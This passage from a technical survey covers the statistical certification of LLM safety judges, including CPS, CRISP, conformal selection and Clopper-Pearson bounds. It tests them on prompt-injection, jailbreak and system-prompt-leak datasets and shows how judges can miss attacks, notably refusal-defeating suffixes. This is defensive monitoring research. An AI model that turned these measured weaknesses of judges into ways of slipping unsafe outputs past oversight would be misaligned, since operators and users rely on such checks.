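Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on four datasets. BIPIA contains documents that may hide injected instructions, and Deepset contains user prompts that may be injections or jailbreaks. In the other two, the judge checks a model's responses for leaks of a confidential system prompt (SPL) or disclosures of personal information (SID). The certification sets contained 903 malicious examples for BIPIA, 149 for Deepset, 140 for SPL and 889 for SID, with roughly similar numbers of benign examples. The table shows test results with gpt-5.4-mini as the judge and δ = 0.10. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the benign pass rate.

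| Dataset | Target α | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 0.10 | none certified | 0.01, 0.78 |
| BIPIA | 0.20 | none certified | 0.14, 0.85 |
| BIPIA | 0.30 | 0.17, 0.86 | 0.18, 0.89 |
| Deepset | 0.10 | none certified | 0.04, 0.94 |
| Deepset | 0.20 | 0.09, 0.99 | 0.05, 0.99 |
| Deepset | 0.30 | 0.15, 1.00 | 0.09, 1.00 |
| SPL | 0.30 | 0.21, 0.78 | 0.08, 0.60 |
| SID | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.97 | 0.22, 0.96 |

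Every certified prompt met its target on the test data, as did every prompt certified with an older judge, gpt-4o-mini, on the two injection datasets. Across both judges, CPS certified no prompt in 4 of the 12 injection settings, while CRISP certified one in all 12. Jawad and colleagues also reran CRISP with gpt-4o-mini on 50 fresh splits of BIPIA. At α = 0.20, it certified a prompt on 49 splits and met the target on all 49, with a mean miss rate of 0.09. The guarantee allows failures on up to a tenth of splits, so the method is rather conservative here.

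Small samples explain part of CPS's trouble. On Deepset at α = 0.10, each of the 20 candidates is tested at a failure probability of 0.5% and passes only if it misses at most 5 of the 149 attacks (3.4%). A single prompt tested at a failure probability of 10% could miss 9. On BIPIA a candidate may miss 67 of 903 (7.4%), so the candidates themselves are probably the larger problem there. GEPA, the optimiser that wrote them, optimises for average accuracy, and the prompt it produced when run once on the full training set missed 40% of the BIPIA attacks.

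### From the miss rate to the unsafe share

By the odds formula, φ rises with π and β and falls as s rises. The table gives two values of the unsafe share for CRISP's BIPIA prompt at α = 0.10, both using the prompt's measured pass rate of 0.78. The first uses the certified cap on the miss rate, and the second uses the miss rate measured on the test set.

| Base rate, π | φ at the certified cap, β = 0.10 | φ at the measured rate, β = 0.01 |
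|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.013% |
| 50% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 54% | 10% |

The certificate supports only the middle column. If a user wants at most 1% of approved inputs to be malicious, the cap is enough as long as the base rate is below 7.3%. The test set would have supported a tighter limit, because it involved a single finished prompt and no search. A measured rate of 0.01 on 294 attacks means two to four misses, so the 95% upper limit on β is between 2% and 3%.

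Choosing the prompt with the highest pass rate under a cap on the miss rate does not necessarily give the lowest share of malicious inputs among approvals. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA at α = 0.10, CPS reached a miss rate of 0.06 and a pass rate of 0.84, compared with 0.02 and 0.58 for CRISP. The ratio of miss rate to pass rate, β/s, is therefore 0.071 for CPS and 0.034 for CRISP. At any low base rate of malicious inputs, their share among approvals would be about twice as high with CPS.

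### Why a bound on the base rate is indispensable

The calibration data for β come only from unsafe outputs, and the data for s only from safe ones. Both samples therefore have the same distribution whether the share of unsafe outputs in the traffic, π, is 1% or 99%, and a bound on φ calculated from these samples alone can't account for the difference. Yet for a judge with β = 10% and s = 78%, the unsafe share φ is 0.13% in the first case and 93% in the second. For any β above zero, φ can take every value between 0 and 1 as π varies, so the only bound valid for every π is 100%. This argument doesn't apply if the miss rate is exactly zero, but no finite sample can establish that it is.

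The pass rate s needs a lower bound too. If s could be close to zero, nearly all the approvals might be unsafe even at a low base rate. Jawad and colleagues prove a utility guarantee only relative to the other certified prompts. With the 897 benign certification examples in BIPIA and a further 10% failure probability, the pass rate of CRISP's choice is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's. A prompt that blocks everything has zero risk and can be certified, and if no other prompt is certified, the guarantee holds with s = 0.

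A valid conversion therefore combines an upper limit π_U on the base rate, an upper limit β_U on the miss rate and a lower limit s_L on the pass rate:

φ ≤ π_U β_U / (π_U β_U + (1 − π_U) s_L).

Each limit can fail, so the operator must divide the total failure probability among them. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which certifies predictions for clinical decisions, uses Clopper–Pearson limits in both directions and splits its failure probability equally among all its tests. The lower limit is the smallest rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would still have probability at least δ.

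For CRISP's prompt on BIPIA, the bound on β already has a 10% failure probability. The judge allowed about 236 of the 303 benign test examples, which gives a lower limit on s of about 73% with a failure probability of 2.5%. If the operator also labels 1,000 random inputs from her traffic and finds 10 malicious ones, the upper limit on π is 1.8%, again with a failure probability of 2.5%. The three limits together give φ ≤ 0.26%, with a total failure probability of 15%. The simple calculation at π = 1%, which ignored the uncertainty in π and s, gave half that figure. An operator who wanted a total of 10% would have to run CRISP at a smaller δ, and might then certify a worse prompt or none at all.

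*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is zero whenever a sample contains no harmful output. This does not affect the conversion, which needs only an upper limit on π.

An operator with a random labelled sample of her traffic could also certify φ directly, which is the subject of the next section. The conversion is useful because it combines data from different sources. Ten malicious inputs are too few to bound a miss rate tightly, but she can take the miss rate from a benchmark with 903, provided that its attacks resemble those in her traffic.

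Unlabelled traffic can supply a ceiling on π as well. The overall approval rate, a = πβ + (1 − π)s, is visible in any log. Since s cannot exceed 1, it follows that

π ≤ (1 − a)/(1 − β_U), and therefore φ ≤ β_U(1 − a) / (a(1 − β_U)).

If the judge approves 77% of all inputs and its miss rate is at most 10%, the base rate is at most 26% and the unsafe share at most 3.3%. This bound is much looser than 0.26%, but it requires no labels from traffic and no lower limit on s. It assumes that the certified miss rate holds for the attacks that arrive in traffic.

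### Certificates with other denominators

Some published guarantees resemble a bound on β or φ but apply to rates with a different denominator. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) lets a classifier decline to decide, so a judge could approve an output, reject it or refer it to a human. The paper bounds two "selective" error rates at once, one for each true class. Each is the share of errors among the items of that class that received a decision. If a judge approves 10 of 200 unsafe outputs, rejects 90 and refers 100, the ordinary miss rate is 10/200, or 5%, but the selective miss rate is 10/100, or 10%.

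Neither figure is the unsafe share, and Rava and Gang warn that controlling errors among items assigned to a class does not control errors among items that belong to it. A conversion requires three quantities, and their certificate bounds two of them, the selective errors. If both are at most 10%, then among the outputs that received a decision, an approval divides the odds of being unsafe by at least 9. The certificate does not supply the third quantity, the unsafe fraction of those decided outputs. This fraction generally differs from π because the judge may refer unsafe outputs more often than safe ones.

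*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) measures risk over all final outputs. Its system checks a model's text claim by claim as the model writes it, and goes back to rewrite any claim that a guardrail model flags. Every prompt ends in a released output, so there are no rejected outputs to exclude from the denominator. The "conformal safety risk" is an upper bound on the average, over prompts, of the guardrail model's own probability that the final output is unsafe. The proof bounds only this average, although the theorem appears to bound the risk of each output.

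With trusted labels and prompts drawn from real traffic, the same calculation would bound the unsafe share of what users receive, but Kang and colleagues used neither. Their scores come from guardrail models such as Llama Guard 3, so a kind of harm that the guardrail model overlooks adds nothing to the certified risk. They acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of that model. Their prompts come from two benchmarks of harmful requests, with suffixes optimised to defeat the model's refusals. A risk below 0.10 on those prompts applies only to attacks, and converting it into a rate for ordinary users would require knowing how often such attacks occur.

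## How is an approval threshold certified from labelled outputs?

The conversion in the last section needed three limits because its labels came from separate pools of unsafe and safe outputs. An operator who can label a random sample of the outputs the judge approves needs only one. She fixes a score threshold, draws n outputs at random from those above it, and has people label them. Each draw is unsafe with probability φ, whatever base rate, miss rate and pass rate produce that value. Applying the Clopper–Pearson limit from the last section to the number of unsafe outputs in the sample therefore gives an upper limit on φ.

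If none of the n outputs is unsafe, she can certify the target α when (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, the same condition as in the umbrella algorithm. The table gives the smallest n that meets this condition at δ = 5%, and the number needed if one output is unsafe.

| Target α for the unsafe share | Labels needed, none unsafe | Labels needed, one unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

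The sample size in the first column is close to 3/α, so a target ten times as strict requires ten times as many labels. For a judge to be likely to pass, the true unsafe share among the outputs it approves must be well below α. If that share is half of α, a sample of this size has only about a 22% chance of containing no unsafe outputs. If it is a tenth of α, the chance is 74%.

### Why the threshold has to come before the labels

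Operators rarely know in advance which threshold they want. The bound is no longer guaranteed to hold if they label a few hundred outputs, try every threshold on them and keep the most lenient one that passes.

Suppose an operator labels 153 outputs, with α and δ both at 5%. Suppose also that the judge's scores are unrelated to safety and the unsafe share is just above 5% at every threshold, so any certificate she issues is false. If she fixes one threshold beforehand, she issues a certificate with probability at most 5%. If she tries them all, she can issue one when there are no unsafe outputs among the 59 with the highest scores, at most one among the top 93, at most two among the top 124, or at most three among all 153. The chance that she passes at least one of these tests is about 10.6%, and it keeps growing as she adds labels and thresholds.

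She could choose the threshold on one labelled set and certify it on another, which is valid but leaves fewer labels for each step. She could use the Bonferroni correction, testing each of K thresholds at δ/K. Or she could use fixed-sequence testing, which goes back to Peter Bauer's (1991) work on clinical trials. She orders the thresholds before seeing any labels, usually from strictest to most lenient. She then tests each in turn at the full δ, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

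The invented figures below show how the three approaches differ. The counts are cumulative, since every output above 0.99 is also above 0.95.

| Threshold | Labelled approvals | Unsafe | 95% upper limit | At most 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 0 | 3.7% | yes |
| 0.95 | 150 | 2 | 4.1% | yes |
| 0.90 | 220 | 6 | 5.3% | no |
| 0.80 | 400 | 11 | 4.5% | yes |

An uncorrected search would select a threshold of 0.80. Fixed-sequence testing stops at 0.90, where the test fails, and returns 0.95. Bonferroni requires each of the four thresholds to pass at a failure probability of 1.25%, and none does.

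Fixed-sequence testing can use the full δ for each test because it stops at the first threshold it fails to certify. It can therefore certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first one in the order whose true unsafe share exceeds α, which happens with probability at most δ. The order must be fixed in advance, but the unsafe share doesn't have to rise steadily as the threshold falls. If the share rises and then falls again, the procedure may stop too early, and the operator loses approvals she could have had.

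If the first threshold tested has fewer than 59 labelled approvals, it cannot pass at α = 5%, and the procedure ends without certifying any threshold. Unlabelled traffic shows how many outputs score above each threshold, so the operator can use last month's logs to choose her list of thresholds before labelling any outputs.

Learn then Test, a 2022 framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues, generalises this. For each candidate setting, it uses the labelled data to compute a p-value for the null hypothesis that the setting's risk exceeds α. It then applies any procedure that controls the familywise error rate, where a false rejection means certifying a setting that is too risky. The settings can be thresholds, pairs of thresholds or prompts, and the operator may again pick any certified setting. The CPS procedure of Jawad and colleagues has this form.

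### Judges that may abstain

Most work on language models uses these tools for selective prediction, where a model declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The fraction of cases it answers is its coverage. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) applies this to judges that compare two responses and predict which one people would prefer. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the judge agrees with the human majority on at least a fraction 1 − α of the pairs for which it issues a verdict. The paper finds the threshold by fixed-sequence testing with Clopper–Pearson limits, starting from the highest confidence.

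How often the judge abstains depends on its confidence score. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4-turbo's probability for its own verdict differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because of overconfidence. *Trust or Escalate* replaces this probability with "Simulated Annotators", a method that gives the judge the same pair five times, each time with example preferences from a different human annotator, and averages the five probabilities. This cut the gap to 9.5 points. The paper also arranges judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B judges each pair first, GPT-3.5-turbo judges the pairs on which Mistral-7B's confidence is too low, and GPT-4-turbo judges those that remain. The system abstains if none of the three is confident enough.

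*Trust or Escalate* tested the cascade on 1,000 random splits of two datasets, with 500 labelled pairs for calibration and δ = 10%. In the paper's table below, "success" is the share of splits on which agreement in the test data reached the target.

| Method | TL;DR summaries, 90% target: coverage, success | Chatbot Arena, 85% target: coverage, success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, always answers | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
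| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by the observed error | 57.7%, 47.5% | 60.9%, 54.4% |
| Cascade, fixed-sequence testing | 55.7%, 90.8% | 63.2%, 91.0% |

The middle row uses the most lenient threshold at which the observed calibration error meets the target. It misses the target on about half the splits, much as the naive threshold did in the simulations of Tong and colleagues. The cascade meets the target about as often as δ requires, with only slightly lower coverage, but it also uses other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the threshold is chosen. The guarantee can also hold with a weak judge. When Mixtral-8×7B replaced GPT-4-turbo in the cascade, an 80% target on Chatbot Arena still held on 90.8% of splits, but coverage fell from 77.6% to 68.3%.

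A follow-up, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, objects that the method relies on disagreement becoming rarer as confidence rises, which may not be true in practice. It trains a dedicated confidence estimator instead. If the thresholds are a finite list fixed beforehand, a violation of this assumption seems to lower coverage without invalidating the guarantee, by the argument given above for fixed-sequence testing. A better estimator is still useful because it can reduce the loss of coverage.

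### The price of searching over two thresholds

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) covers factual judgments rather than preferences. The judge reads a question and another model's answer, and returns True or False. If the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it runs a web search, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold, and abstains if not. Badshah and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pair of thresholds, errors among accepted verdicts are independent and equally probable, so the Clopper–Pearson limit holds with probability 1 − δ.

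The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering benchmarks, half of them for calibration, and tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on answers from two models. Retrieval raised coverage on the benchmark NQ-Open from 7% to 82% when Qwen3-8B both answered and judged at α = 20%. On another benchmark, HotpotQA, the full system reached 74% coverage, compared with 7% for a control in which the judge reconsidered its verdict without new evidence.

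However, the pair of thresholds comes from a search over all combinations of observed uncertainty values, which can include up to a million pairs for 1,000 calibration questions. Badshah and colleagues don't correct for this search in their main results, but they acknowledge the omission in an appendix and rerun the calibration with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows the coverage they report for Qwen3-8B.

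| Benchmark | α | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 15% | 91% | 64% |
| PopQA | 10% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 74% | 30% |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error probability by a million, the number of threshold pairs. At α = 10%, certifying a pair then requires at least 160 accepted verdicts, even if none are wrong, compared with 29 for a single test. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too conservative here, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts, and that the coverage one could validly certify is closer to the uncorrected figures. That is plausible, but nobody has certified it. Fixed-sequence testing along a single path of threshold pairs, chosen in advance, would avoid most of the loss from the correction.

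In all 32 combinations of model, judge and benchmark, the error rate averaged over 100 random splits was at or below the target. This doesn't show that the guarantee holds, because the guarantee applies to each split. With an average of 14%, a target of 15% and a spread of one or two points between splits, many splits could exceed 15%. Jung and colleagues report the share of splits that met the target, which is the right check for this kind of guarantee.

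*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of limit to a model's own answers. The system accepts an answer when the model's uncertainty is at or below a threshold. It bounds the share of wrong answers among those it accepts and chooses the largest threshold whose bound meets the target. A reimplementation later used as a baseline tests every observed uncertainty value as a threshold and keeps the largest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. This search has the same defect as the 153-label example, although the damage is probably small with one threshold and thousands of labels.

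### Bounds that hold in expectation

The methods so far guarantee that a bad certificate is unlikely. A weaker guarantee is that the error rate is at most α on average over calibration sets and new cases together. This requires fewer labels, but it allows thresholds that are too lenient on some calibration sets if lower error rates on others offset them.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control*, abbreviate their method to LEC. Write S = 1 if the system accepts an answer and E = 1 if the answer is wrong. The share of wrong answers among those accepted is at most α exactly when

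E[S(E − α)] ≤ 0,

where the outer E[·] denotes an expected value. In this sum each accepted wrong answer costs 1 − α and each accepted right answer earns α. On the calibration data, LEC requires the total over accepted answers to be at most −1, and the −1 is a reserve for the one new case. With R accepted answers of which V are wrong, the rule is

V + 1 ≤ αR.

It then takes the most lenient threshold that satisfies this. With no errors, 20 accepted answers are enough for α = 5% and 100 for α = 1%, compared with 59 and 299 for a 95% guarantee.

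On 8,000 TriviaQA questions, half of them used for calibration, with Qwen2.5-14B and α = 5%, LEC accepted 71.9% of the correct answers and a Clopper–Pearson threshold accepted 62.4%. Wang and colleagues also route questions that one model declines to another. On CommonsenseQA at α = 5%, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions, and adding LLaMA-3.1-8B as the second model raised this to 33.9%. The two thresholds had to be calibrated jointly, because the system as a whole exceeded the target when they were calibrated separately at the same α. This is as expected from the earlier arithmetic on a judge behind a filter, since the second model receives only questions that were difficult for the first.

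The theorem behind LEC can't be right as stated. Suppose 6% of answers are wrong and the uncertainty scores carry no information about which ones. Then 6% of the accepted answers are wrong at any threshold, so a rule that guarantees 5% could never accept anything. But LEC accepts some answers whenever the 20 most confident calibration answers are all right, which has a probability of 0.94²⁰, or 29%. The proof treats the new answer as interchangeable with the calibration answers even after the threshold is fixed, although the threshold was fitted to the calibration answers alone. This seems to have done little harm in the experiments. With OpenChat-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, for example, the average error was 4.97% against a target of 5%. The scores there were informative and the calibration sets had about 5,000 questions, so chance had little effect on the threshold. An operator with 60 labels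 and a mediocre judge can't assume the flaw will do as little harm.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) extend the same threshold rule to pairwise judging in *SCOPE*, and the same doubt applies. Their scoring method addresses position bias, the tendency of judges to favour a response because it comes first or second. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities and computes the entropy of the result, so a judge whose preference changes with the order counts as uncertain. They tested four judges, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, on 2,000 pairs from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. At α = 10%, average error over 1,000 splits was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

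### Approvals and rejections in one denominator

Several of these papers use the term "false discovery rate" for the rate they bound. Whether that rate is the unsafe share φ depends on what the system accepts.

| Method | What the system accepts | What counts as an error | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | a preference for either response | people prefer the other one | probability 1 − δ |
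| *COIN* | a model's answer | the answer is wrong | probability 1 − δ |
| LEC | a model's answer | the answer is wrong | in expectation, with a flawed proof |
| *SCOPE* | a preference for either response | people prefer the other one | in expectation, with a flawed proof |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | a verdict of True or False | the verdict is wrong | probability 1 − δ for a fixed pair of thresholds |

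In *COIN* and LEC, accepting an answer means releasing it, so their error rate is φ with "wrong" in place of "unsafe". In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the system also accepts the verdict False. A wrong True releases a false answer, as when the judge confirmed that the flag of Chad is plain green, while a wrong False discards a correct answer, for instance because the search results did not contain its exact wording. The certified error rate includes both. Preference judgments differ even more from approvals, because a judge makes no error when it correctly picks the less harmful of two harmful responses.

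Suppose a safety judge issues 1,000 confident verdicts. It rejects 900 outputs, all of them unsafe, and approves 100, of which 40 are unsafe. The error rate over all verdicts is 40/1,000, or 4%, but the unsafe share of approvals is 40/100, or 40%. LEC's rule would pass this judge at α = 5%, because the 40 errors plus one make 41, which is less than 5% of 1,000, or 50. The Clopper–Pearson limit on the pooled error is 5.2%, slightly above α. The judge misses only about 4% of unsafe outputs (40 of 940) and approves every safe one. Its approvals are still 40% unsafe because 94% of the outputs it judges are unsafe, and the many easy rejections keep the pooled error low.

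In general, if a fraction a of the verdicts are approvals, and a fraction ρ of the rejected outputs are in fact safe, then

pooled error = aφ + (1 − a)ρ, and therefore φ ≤ pooled error / a.

In the example, a is 10%, so a pooled bound of 5.2% implies only that φ is at most 52%. The judge in the first worked example approves 88% of outputs, so a pooled bound there would limit φ almost as tightly as it limits the pooled error. The bound would still be useless, because that judge wrongly rejects 980 safe outputs, which raises its pooled error to 9.9%. No pooled certificate could come close to its unsafe share of 0.11%, which is the figure that matters to the people who receive the outputs.

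### Calibrating on approvals alone

The repair is to change what counts as acceptance. The system accepts an output when the judge approves it with a score above the threshold, an error is an unsafe output among these, and rejections leave the calculation altogether. Nothing in the argument for the Clopper–Pearson limit or fixed-sequence testing has to change, because whether the judge approves is settled by the output and the threshold, before anyone looks at the label. (Choosing approvals from a batch with conformal p-values is another route, and the next section describes it.)

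The judge with 40 unsafe approvals out of 100 would then fail, with an upper limit of about 49%. Raising the threshold might help, but it leaves fewer labelled approvals to calculate the limit from. Even if all 40 unsafe approvals were in the lower half of the scores, the 50 approvals in the upper half would give a limit of 5.8%, which is still above a 5% target.

The number of labels needed depends on how the operator collects them. If she already has a labelled random sample of all traffic, only the approvals in it count. If the judge approves 10% of outputs, she needs about 2,990 labelled outputs to get 299 approvals, and about 29,950 to get the 2,995 required for a 0.1% target. If the judge approves 88%, she needs only about 340 labelled outputs to get 299 approvals.

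Someone who has no labels yet can run the judge first and have people label only the outputs it approves, to avoid wasting labels. But she has to draw the sample at the most lenient threshold she is willing to consider, so stricter thresholds will have fewer labels. If the strictest threshold approves a third as many outputs as the most lenient, she needs about 900 labels in total to have 299 at the strictest. To learn how many safe outputs the judge rejects, she also has to label some of the rejected outputs.

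## How does conformal selection choose which outputs to approve?

The certificates in the last section apply to a threshold that the operator uses on all later outputs. Conformal selection instead finds a cut-off for each batch of new outputs by comparing their scores with those of a labelled calibration set, and it approves every output above the cut-off. On average over calibration sets and batches, at most a fraction α of the approvals are unsafe, so the method controls the FDR.

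*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced the method as a way to use a model's predictions to choose which job applicants to interview and which drug candidates to test in the laboratory. Jin and Candès also suggest a use similar to a safety judge's, in which a hospital lets a model clear low-risk patients, leaves the others to doctors, and limits the share of high-risk patients among those cleared. Gui and colleagues later applied the method to the outputs of language models and called the result Conformal Alignment.

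Conformal prediction, the older technique on which both papers build, does not give this guarantee. For each case it produces a set of possible labels, and the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, averaged over all cases. Errors can be much more common among the cases whose set contains only the desired label. Jin and Candès selected such cases from molecules tested against HIV, of which 3% were active. At 90% confidence, about four in five of the selected molecules were inactive, and at 99% confidence more than a third still were. The 90% guarantee held, but only as an average over all molecules. In round numbers, 100 of every 1,000 molecules got "active" as their only label and 80 of these were inactive, so these errors made up 8% of all molecules and 80% of those selected.

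### Ranking a new output against the unsafe ones

For each new output, the null hypothesis is that the output is unsafe. Suppose the calibration set has n outputs, and a higher score from the judge means safer. The conformal p-value of a new output is

p = (1 + number of unsafe calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that very few outputs known to be unsafe scored as well as the one being tested. Safe calibration outputs count towards n but not towards the numerator. The formula uses only the order of the judge's scores, so they don't have to be probabilities.

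These p-values have a weaker property than the ones in statistics textbooks. A textbook p-value is at most 5% in no more than 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true. For a conformal p-value, Jin and Candès guarantee only the joint statement

P(the output is unsafe and p ≤ t) ≤ t.

If 10% of outputs are unsafe, this allows up to 30% of the unsafe outputs to have a p-value of 3% or less. The p-value therefore doesn't bound the miss rate, nor is it the chance that the output is unsafe.

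An operator who approved every output with a p-value of at most 5% would limit the unsafe approvals per output judged to 5%. The unsafe share of her approvals could still be far higher if she approved few outputs. To bound the share, the p-value limit has to depend on how many outputs she approves, and the procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1995 along with the FDR does this. For a batch of m new outputs it has three steps:

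1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Approve the k outputs with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no k qualifies.

### A batch of 200

Suppose an operator has 999 labelled calibration outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, and 200 new outputs to judge at α = 5%. To approve 120 of them, she needs the 120th smallest p-value to be at most 0.05 × 120/200 = 0.03. Since n + 1 is 1,000, at most 29 unsafe calibration outputs may score above the cut-off. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of approvals. Its last column gives invented counts of the unsafe calibration outputs that score at least as high as the k-th best new output.

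| Approvals, k | Largest p-value allowed | Unsafe calibration outputs allowed | Unsafe calibration outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | 1% | 9 | 11 |
| 80 | 2% | 19 | 18 |
| 120 | 3% | 29 | 29 |
| 160 | 4% | 39 | 52 |
| 200 | 5% | 49 | 97 |

The procedure uses the largest k that passes, so if no k above 120 qualifies, the operator approves 120 outputs even though the conditions for 4 and 40 fail. Fixed-sequence testing would have approved nothing here. The operator can never approve just one, two or three outputs from this batch, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000 (0.1%) and even three approvals would require p-values of 0.075% or less.

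The rule in effect estimates the unsafe share of approved outputs at each cut-off. The p-value of 3% at the cut-off is a slightly high estimate of the fraction of all outputs that are both unsafe and above it. For 200 new outputs, this gives an estimated 6 unsafe approvals, or 5% of the 120 approved. The operator approves as many outputs as she can while keeping this estimated share at or below α.

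The judge in this example is poor. It scores 29 of the 100 unsafe calibration outputs above the cut-off, a miss rate of about 29%, so a red team would find it easy to get unsafe outputs approved. It also approves only about 114 of the roughly 180 safe outputs in the batch, a power of 63%. The unsafe share of approved outputs is nevertheless about 5%, half the base rate.

About 60% of the new outputs are above the cut-off, so about 600 calibration outputs should be too. With 600 labelled approvals, a Clopper–Pearson certificate at α = δ = 5% would allow only about 20 unsafe ones, compared with 29 here. The certificate is stricter because its bound holds with 95% confidence, while conformal selection bounds only the average share of unsafe outputs among those approved.

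Batch size also matters, because a chatbot's outputs arrive one at a time. In a batch of one, an output is approved if its p-value is at most α. The operator would then approve every output for which at most 49 unsafe calibration outputs score at least as high. In the example, she would approve between 120 and 160 of the 200 and could expect 10 of those approved, or more than 6%, to be unsafe. This doesn't violate the theorem, because in a batch of one the FDR equals the expected number of unsafe approvals per output judged.

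### Why the bound holds

Jin and Candès prove that the FDR is at most α for any judge, any base rate and any sample sizes, under three conditions. The scoring rule must not depend on the calibration outputs or the new ones. Each new output must be exchangeable with the calibration outputs, given the other new outputs. No two scores may be equal, but adding a little random noise breaks ties.

The proof starts by listing a new output, j, together with the n calibration outputs. The unsafe outputs come first, from the highest score to the lowest, followed by the safe ones. Because the outputs are exchangeable, j is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places. If j is unsafe, its place is one more than the number of unsafe calibration outputs above it, so its p-value is its place divided by n + 1. If j is unsafe and its p-value is at most t, it must therefore be in the first t(n + 1) places.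 The probability of that is at most t, which proves the joint statement above.

For the whole batch, let R be the number of approvals. Each unsafe approval adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so

FDR = Σⱼ E[1{j is unsafe and approved} / R],

where 1{·} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. It is enough to show that each of the m terms is at most α/m. The difficulty is that R depends on the same calibration outputs as j's p-value.

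To get around this, Jin and Candès recalculate the other p-values as though j belonged to the calibration set, counting j in place of the 1 that the formula adds. Suppose j is unsafe and approved. The new outputs that score below j keep their p-values. Those that score above j get slightly smaller ones, but the procedure had already approved them. R therefore stays the same, even if j's own p-value is also set to zero.

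The recalculated R depends on the other new outputs and on the pool of n + 1, but not on which member of the pool is j. Given the pool and the other new outputs, R is therefore fixed, while j's place is still random. An unsafe j is approved only if it falls in the first αR(n + 1)/m places, which has probability at most αR/m. If approved, it adds 1/R to the unsafe share of approved outputs, so it adds at most α/m to the expected share, and the m new outputs together add at most α.

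The threshold rule of LEC in the last section looks almost the same. LEC requires V + 1 ≤ αR, where V and R both come from the calibration set. Conformal selection requires

(V + 1) × m/(n + 1) ≤ αR,

where V still comes from the calibration set but R is the number of new outputs above the cut-off. The case that refuted LEC's theorem, with 6% of answers wrong and uninformative scores, does no harm here. The FDR can still be 5%, provided that the procedure approves nothing in at least one batch out of six. (What such an average is worth for a single batch is the subject of the next section.)

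### Why the base rate can stay unknown

Conformal selection doesn't require the upper limit on π that the operator needed to convert a bound on the miss rate into a bound on the unsafe share. The p-value's numerator counts only unsafe outputs and its denominator counts all outputs, so the ratio directly estimates the product πβ, the fraction of all outputs that are unsafe and above the cut-off. The operator can count the new outputs above the cut-off, which gives the denominator of the unsafe share.

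But π must be at least as high in the calibration set as in the batch. If 20% of the new outputs in the example were unsafe instead of 10%, the estimate of 6 unsafe approvals would be half the true number. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) shows that the FDR bound holds if unsafe outputs are at least as common in the calibration population as in the new one, provided that their scores have the same distribution in both. Adding unsafe outputs with that score distribution to the calibration set therefore keeps the bound valid but reduces the number of approvals. Calibrating on a random part of the batch, as in the example of last week's log, meets the condition.

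In an appendix, Jin and Candès describe a version that uses only the unsafe calibration outputs. It divides by the number of those outputs plus one, so the p-value estimates β alone. In the example, the denominator falls from 1,000 to 101, so the procedure can approve 120 outputs only if at most 2 unsafe calibration outputs score above the cut-off, down from 29.

In exchange, the bound holds whatever the base rate of the batch is. This is consistent with the earlier result that no bound on φ can follow from unsafe and safe samples alone, because that result concerned a fixed approval rule, whereas this version adjusts its cut-off to the batch. It calculates how many approvals there would be if every new output were unsafe, and approves only when the actual number is at least 1/α times as large. It uses the same information as the earlier ceiling on π from unlabelled traffic. An operator whose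 only unsafe examples come from a red team could use this version, as long as those examples score like the unsafe outputs in her batch.

### Question answering and chest X-rays

Gui and colleagues tested Conformal Alignment on two kinds of task. The first was question answering, with 8,000 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 7,700 from CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. The models OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat wrote the answers. An answer counted as aligned if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.3.

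The judge was a small classifier, usually a logistic regression in the main experiments. For each question, the model wrote 20 answers, and the classifier predicted whether the first was right from the agreement among all 20 and the model's own estimate of its correctness. Gui and colleagues used 20% of the labelled questions to tune these features, 50% to train the classifier and 30% for calibration. They then applied the selection to 500 new questions, and repeated the experiment 500 times for each setting.

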